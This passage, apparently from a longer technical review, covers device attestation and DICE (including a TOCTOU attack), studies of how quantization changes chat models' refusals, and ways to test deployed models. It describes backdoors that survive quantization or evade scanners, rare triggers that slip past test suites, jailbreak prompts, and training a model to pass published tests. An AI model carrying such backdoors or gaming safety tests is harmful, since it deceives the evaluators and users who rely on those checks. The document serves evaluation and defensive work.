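| Medium | 77 KB | 45 KB |
| Large | 113 KB | 47 KB |

Any of these would fit alongside the 96 KB classifier on a board with 1 MB of flash and 0.38 MB of RAM. On a chip with 64 KB of RAM, the medium version would leave about 20 KB free. The classifier's first layer needs 19 KB for its input and output alone, so there would be almost no RAM left for the application.

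The small version saves space partly by leaving out public-key cryptography, according to Trusted Firmware-M's design document. The device and the verifier then have to share a secret key, and anyone who steals the verifier's copy can forge evidence.

A secure area that small also can't keep most models secret. The classifier would normally run on the application's side of the chip, where a compromised application could read it after decryption. Attestation can still stop a maker from sending the model to a device that started with the wrong firmware. If the model is part of the firmware image, the image's measurement covers it. The standard evidence doesn't cover a model that the application loads later from a separate file, so the application has to check that file's signature itself.

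Chips without TrustZone-M can use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard that needs very little hardware. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) explains the method. Each chip has a unique secret, which it combines at start-up with the hash of the first piece of changeable software:

identity = one-way function(device secret, software hash)

The chip calculates an identity from a secret and the first piece of software it runs, then blocks access to the secret until the next restart. Changing even one bit of that software produces a completely different identity, which nobody can predict without the secret. The first piece of software repeats the process for the application and gives it an attestation key that depends on the application's hash. An altered application therefore gets a key that the server doesn't recognise.

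The same calculation could protect a model on a device that is always offline. The maker would encrypt the model with a key that only the approved firmware on that chip can derive, so the device wouldn't need a server to unlock it. But the maker couldn't revoke the model remotely, and would have to encrypt it again for each device whenever the firmware changed.

DICE measures software only at start-up. Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022), in *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*, exploited this on a Cortex-M4, using a memory flaw they had added to the application for the test. They took over the approved application while it was running, saved its valid attestation key and changed the firmware. After a restart, the chip calculated a different key, but the malicious code used the saved one and the server still accepted the device. The attack worked over a wireless network, and an attacker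 who had bought and studied one device could repeat it on every other device with the same firmware.

Hristozov and colleagues recommend fixing such flaws through updates, adding more inputs to the key calculation, and using secure boot. Secure boot would have refused to start the altered firmware, so a device that sends evidence to a server still needs to check its own software.

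## Testing the model that is actually shipped: a 2026 study of refusals after compression

Attestation can confirm that a phone is running an approved model, but somebody has to test that model before approving it. Tests of a chat model usually check whether it refuses harmful requests. Dardini and colleagues used backdoors to show that test results for the source model may not hold for the quantized one. Compression can also change a model's refusals even without an attack.

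In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li and colleagues measured such changes in six open language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They made four compressed versions of each model: one quantized to 8 bits, one quantized to 4 bits, and two pruned by setting the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights to zero. They gave every version the same 100 harmful prompts from a public collection and used keywords to sort the replies into refusals and compliance. They then compared each compressed version with its source model on two measures:

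flip rate = share of prompts whose outcome changed in either direction

refusal-loss rate = share of prompts that the source model refused and the compressed version did not

The second definition does not specify whether the share is of all 100 prompts or only of those the source model refused. It is almost certainly of all 100, because every reported rate is a whole percentage. If the share were only of refused prompts, five losses for a source model that had refused 87 would be 5.75%. Subtracting the losses from the flips therefore gives the number of prompts that a model refused only after compression. The table shows the 4-bit results, with the last two columns calculated this way.

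| Model | Flips | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 22 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In Li and colleagues' figures, compression changed which prompts the models refused but did not make them refuse less often overall. These results don't support their conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". Across all 24 compressed versions, 270 of 2,400 outcomes flipped, with 145 refusals gained and 125 lost. The largest loss was 14 refusals, in Llama-3.2-1B with 20% pruning, and that version also gained ten.

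Li and colleagues also argue that larger models are more stable, but acknowledge that Mistral is an exception. The two Llama models fit the pattern, with 21 flips for the small one at 4 bits and six for the large one. Mistral-7B flipped on 18 prompts, compared with five for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

The researchers also measured each model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply, which does not seem to predict flips. Uncertainty barely changed in the 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B, although 21 outcomes flipped. It rose most in Qwen2.5-7B, where eight flipped.

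### How much 100 prompts can establish

If a model loses refusals on 5 of 100 prompts, the rate on similar prompts in general could be quite different. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, with p for the observed rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 5 in 100, this gives a range of 2.2% to 11.2%, and for the 2 in 100 that Llama-3.1-8B lost, a range of 0.6% to 7.0%. The ranges overlap so much that the study can't show which of the two Llama models loses refusals more often.

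The net changes are also uncertain. In the 4-bit Llama-3.2-1B, five of the 21 flips were lost refusals. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a result of five or fewer would occur about 1.3% of the time. This suggests that the model became more likely to produce what the detector counts as a refusal, but the evidence is weak because the study compares 24 versions. None of the 24 had a net loss of refusals that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

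The confidence intervals don't account for scoring errors, which could be large. The detector counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of nine terms, including "sorry", "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". A reply that warns "this is illegal" and then gives full instructions counts as a refusal. The detector also counts "I won't help with that" as compliance. Because of such errors, some of the flips may be changes in wording only.

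The models could also write only 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which is often too few to show how a reply would have ended. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, allowed 128 tokens, and 85% of the replies from a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B still reached the limit. Many of those replies opened like refusals and then began to comply.

Using another language model as the judge avoids some of these errors. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) scored replies both ways, and the two refusal rates for one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B differed by 65 percentage points. But these judges make mistakes too. *UniComp* (2026) describes one that agreed with human labels only 61.5% of the time on a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The judge marked a refusal as harmful because the model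 had written it with numbers in place of letters, as the prompt had asked.

Compressed models also produce nonsense, which is neither refusal nor compliance. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), pruning half the weights of a model that processes images and text cut its coherent refusals from 39% to 22%. Its harmful answers also fell, from 61% to 56%, because 22% of its replies had become incoherent. A test that counts only refusals and harmful answers could make the pruned model look safer or less safe than the original, depending on which category includes the incoherent replies.

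Some flips occur even when nobody has changed the model. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four models five times on 876 harmful prompts at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Between 5 and 12% of the prompts still got different labels across runs, partly because of rounding differences on the graphics processor and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Larsen used three labels and five runs, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a flip rate between two versions, but they suggest that a 6% flip rate could be mostly noise. Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs of their source models, which would have measured that noise.

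### Other studies disagree about the direction

Kadadekar found much larger losses. The study compared 51 combinations of six models with GGUF formats and two other common 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ. In nine combinations, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, and a developer who checked only text quality would have approved both versions. But with the popular GGUF format Q4_K_M, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, according to the judge.

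*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) analyzed about 322,000 replies and reached a more reassuring conclusion. In seven of the nine models tested, 4-bit AWQ left the success rate of harmful requests unchanged or lowered it. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, was a bigger problem. At temperature 1, one model's decisions were unstable on 53% of prompts.

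An earlier comparison, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), covered 24 settings and included human assessments. It too found that the effect of a quantization method depended on the model.

Kaya's experiments help explain why the studies disagree. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions and found two changes in opposite directions. When the test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0% before compression. Llama-3.2-3B did not change on that test, but its compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not simply become safer. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either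 test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. If quantization turns a weight of 0.34 into 0.30, the rounding error E is −0.04. Kaya built models with weights of the form

new weight = w + a × E

Setting a = 1 reproduces the quantized weight of 0.30, while a = −1 gives 0.38, which is equally far from the original in the opposite direction. Reversing the errors reversed the estimated change in behaviour in both models, although neither reversed result was statistically significant on its own. Shuffling the errors or replacing them with random noise of the same size gave changes that averaged close to zero. The changes in behaviour after quantization therefore seem to come from the particular pattern of rounding errors, which differs between quantization tools even at the same number of bits.

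This may be why studies of formats with the same name can find opposite results. GPTQ cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by 21 points in Kadadekar's study, but made the model 5 points less compliant in Kaya's. The two studies also used different software and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A developer can't assume that a paper's result for "4-bit quantization" applies to a particular file.

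Inspecting a model's internals is also not enough to tell whether compression has weakened its refusals. Refusal in many chat models depends on a particular direction in their activations. Kadadekar found that this direction barely changed in any AWQ or GPTQ version, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Measuring how well a model predicts ordinary text is no more reliable. With a = 0.5, Kaya's version of Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost as well as the original, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower.

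### Adversarial inputs after compression

Most studies of adversarial inputs report that moderate compression makes little difference to their effect. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked two small networks that classify brain signals. At one attack strength, the accuracy of the first network fell from about 57% to 23%. Versions with 8-bit numbers or with half the weights removed scored between 22 and 24% under the same attack. A version with 70% of its weights removed also scored 24%, but this was not a sign of robustness, because it scored only 26% without an attack, about the same as guessing among four classes.

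*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) also found that pruning had minimal effect without hardware faults. It cites earlier studies that found moderate pruning improved robustness and heavy pruning reduced it. Huckelberry and colleagues cite another study that found 8-bit networks on edge hardware resisted some attacks better than their full-precision versions. However, their own attack on the MLPerf Tiny classifier shows that an 8-bit network can still be easy to fool.

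Rehman and Shafique also showed that testers can do some of this work away from the device. Attacks need gradients, which a quantized program on a device usually doesn't provide, so the researchers attacked a floating-point simulation of the 8-bit network, then ran the same inputs on a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia board for edge devices. The simulation and the board gave the same answer for 95 to 98% of inputs. That is close enough to develop an attack, but the 2 to 5% of inputs on which they differed are a reason to run the final test on the board.

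### Backdoor scanners on 8-bit models

Testers may also want to scan the deployed model for backdoors. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tried five published detection methods on two image classifiers that they had backdoored. A small white square in the corner of an image made each classifier give the attacker's label. The combined detection rate is the share of the ten method-classifier pairings in which the method found the backdoor.

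| Precision | Combined detection rate | Attack success, object photos | Attack success, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 2 of 10 (20%) | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8-bit | 0 of 10 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4-bit, simulated | 1 of 10 (10%) | 91.0% | 99.3% |

The fall from 20% to 0% reflects a change in only one method, Neural Cleanse, which accounted for both successes at full precision. The other four found nothing at any precision, so the experiment can't show whether quantization made them worse. It does show that a clean scan of an 8-bit model is no evidence that the model is safe, because the backdoors kept working.

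Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make a model assign every image to a given class. A backdoored class needs an unusually small change, because the attacker has already built a shortcut to it. On the full-precision object classifier, the backdoored class needed a change of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, every class had exactly the same value, 27.9, so none stood out.

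Pandey and Ye suggest that quantization distorts Neural Cleanse's search. A simpler explanation is that the search received no usable gradients, because they used a PyTorch function whose 8-bit layers don't support gradient calculations. That function normally doesn't quantize convolutional layers, so it probably changed only the classifier's last layer, which would also explain why accuracy stayed the same to the first decimal place. Neural Cleanse still produced different values for different classes in the 4-bit simulation, which ran in floating point.

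If this explanation is right, a defender could regain some ability to detect backdoors by scanning a floating-point simulation of the deployed model, much as Rehman and Shafique did for their attacks. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before quantization, which is sensible for ordinary backdoors but would miss those that only quantization activates. A careful developer would therefore scan both versions.

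### What another tester needs to know

A second tester can check a result only if the first records everything that might change it. For a chat model on a phone, that record would include the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the source file and the deployed file |
| Conversion | Quantization tool, version, settings and calibration data |
| Software | Versions of the runtime and compiler, and the precision of stored intermediate results |
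| Device | Phone model, chip, driver version and whether the accelerator was in use |
| Prompts | Hash of the prompt list, chat template, system instructions and any date they contain |
| Generation | Temperature, random seeds, batch size and maximum length of a reply |
| Scoring | Definitions of the labels, version of the judge and rules for human checks |
| Repetitions | Number of runs for each prompt and how to combine them |
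| Tolerance | Largest acceptable change and the rule for rejection, both fixed in advance |

Some of these entries are easy to overlook. Llama's chat template can insert the current date, so the same test run on two different days would send the model different text. Kaya fixed the date to prevent this. The calibration data also needs a hash, because that data can affect the model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. *Q-resafe* (2025) assesses the safety of models quantized with three kinds of data: ordinary tasks, ten examples that encourage obedience, and harmful requests with harmful answers.

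The model's hash doesn't cover the runtime's settings. While a language model writes, the runtime stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, and many runtimes can quantize that cache to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that quantizing the cache removed 15.2% of Mistral-7B's refusals, while the model's ability to predict text barely changed. Two phones with identical model files but different cache settings could therefore differ in what they refuse.

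Even a complete record doesn't guarantee identical replies. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes tests at temperature 0 in which changing only the GPU type, GPU count and batch size altered scores on a mathematics exam by up to 9%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic largely solved this problem, but a phone model that uses 4-bit weights to save memory is unlikely to use 32-bit arithmetic. A second tester should therefore expect similar refusal rates, though the wording of replies may differ.

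The number of times a test should be repeated depends on the temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that a single run matched the majority label from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. A product that uses a higher temperature should be tested at that temperature.

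### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer wants to ship a 4-bit chat model to phones and will accept a net drop of less than 5 percentage points in its refusal rate. The developer runs the source model on a server and the deployed model on a phone, gives both the same harmful prompts, and scores each reply as a refusal, partial compliance, compliance or nonsense. Partial compliance counts as a lost refusal. So does nonsense, because otherwise a broken model could pass as safe.

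The number of prompts depends on how many outcomes are likely to flip. Kaya's 4-bit models flipped on 8 to 18.5% of prompts, so 15% is a reasonable guess:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × flip rate / tolerance² = 8.57 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 514

With this many prompts, a model whose true net loss is 5 points has about a 5% chance of passing, and a model with no net change has about a 90% chance. The developer rounds the number of prompts up to 600. If the phone generates ten tokens a second and each reply can have up to 256 tokens, the run takes a little over four hours. Halving the tolerance to 2.5 points would require four times as many prompts.

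Let b be the number of refusals lost and c the number gained. The developer calculates

net loss = (b − c) / n

upper limit = net loss + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

and rejects the model unless the upper limit is below 5 points. Three possible outcomes show how the rule works.

| Prompts | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net loss | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 47 | 43 | 0.7 points | 3.3 points | Accept |
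| 600 | 54 | 36 | 3.0 points | 5.6 points | Reject |
| 100 | 8 | 7 | 1.0 point | 7.4 points | Reject, or test more prompts |

The first two models have the same flip rate, 15%, so a developer who looked only at flips could not tell them apart. The third model may be fine, but 100 prompts are too few to show it. The same would be true of Phi-3.5-mini at 4 bits in the study by Li and colleagues. It gained two refusals overall, but the upper limit on its loss is 5.7 points.

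*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a different rule, an exact version of McNemar's test. The test treats each flip as a coin toss and calculates how often chance alone would produce at least as many losses as were observed. For 54 losses among 90 flips, that probability is about 3.7%, so this test would also reject the second model at the 5% level. The test is good for detecting damage but poor as a condition for release, because a developer could avoid rejection by testing very few prompts. Requiring the upper limit to be below the tolerance removes that incentive.

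The developer should run the same comparison on harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the first test. An 8-bit version is a useful control. With Kaya's 8-bit models, the label changed for 3 to 10% of prompts without a significant change in the overall rate, which showed how many of the label changes at 4 bits might be harmless.

People should also check some of the scores without knowing which version wrote each reply. Kaya's automatic judge found harmful content in 21% of one model's replies, compared with 38% in the human labels. The change in Qwen2.5-3B was also larger when estimated from the human labels (19.4 points instead of 6.2), although with a wide margin of error. Kaya was the only human rater, and a company should use at least two.

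### What on-device benchmarks measure

Existing benchmarks for small devices cover little of this. MLPerf Tiny measures accuracy, the time to process one input and, optionally, energy use. MLMark, from the industry group EEMBC, measures speed and accuracy but has no energy test of its own. Both use fixed models and datasets, which makes results reproducible across hardware, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*. They are useful for choosing a chip, but a good score for a benchmark's image classifier doesn't measure whether a developer's own chat model refuses the requests it should on the same chip. Neither benchmark tests adversarial inputs, backdoors or malformed files.

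An accuracy score can also hide many changed answers. The reference version of an MLPerf Tiny classifier gets 173 of 200 images right. A converted version could get 20 of those 173 wrong and 17 of the other 27 right, and still reach the pass mark of 170 with at least 37 answers changed. A developer can find such changes by comparing the two versions image by image, with the same calculation as for refusals.

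*Benchmarking Energy and Latency in TinyML* (2025) criticises MLPerf Tiny for reporting results without measurement uncertainty and for including activity other than inference in its energy figures. Small differences between chips in its results may therefore mean little.

### Why a rare trigger gets through

A test with 600 prompts detects general drift well because every prompt has some chance of revealing it. If compression removes refusals on 5% of harmful prompts, about 30 of the 600 will show the loss. The test would also catch some deliberate attacks, such as the one that made Llama-3.2-1B comply with most harmful requests after quantization.

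A backdoor with a rare trigger leaves the answers to almost all other prompts unchanged. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one of every million prompts, the chance that a random set of 600 contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^600 ≈ 0.06%

Adding prompts barely helps. With 60,000 prompts, the chance is still only about 6%. The attacker, though, can type the phrase whenever it is useful.

Comparing two versions of a model can also miss faults they share. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) note in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that such comparisons reveal a fault only if at least one version gives a different output. If the source model already contains an ordinary backdoor that survives quantization, both versions misbehave in the same way. Even a prompt containing the trigger would then count as no change, unless the tester also scored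 each reply on its own.

Publishing the prompts makes a test easier to repeat, but it also lets an attacker train a model to pass. A developer can keep some prompts secret, show them only to an auditor and publish their hash in advance so that the auditor can check they haven't been changed. This makes it harder to prepare a model for the test, but secret prompts are no more likely than public ones to contain an unknown trigger.
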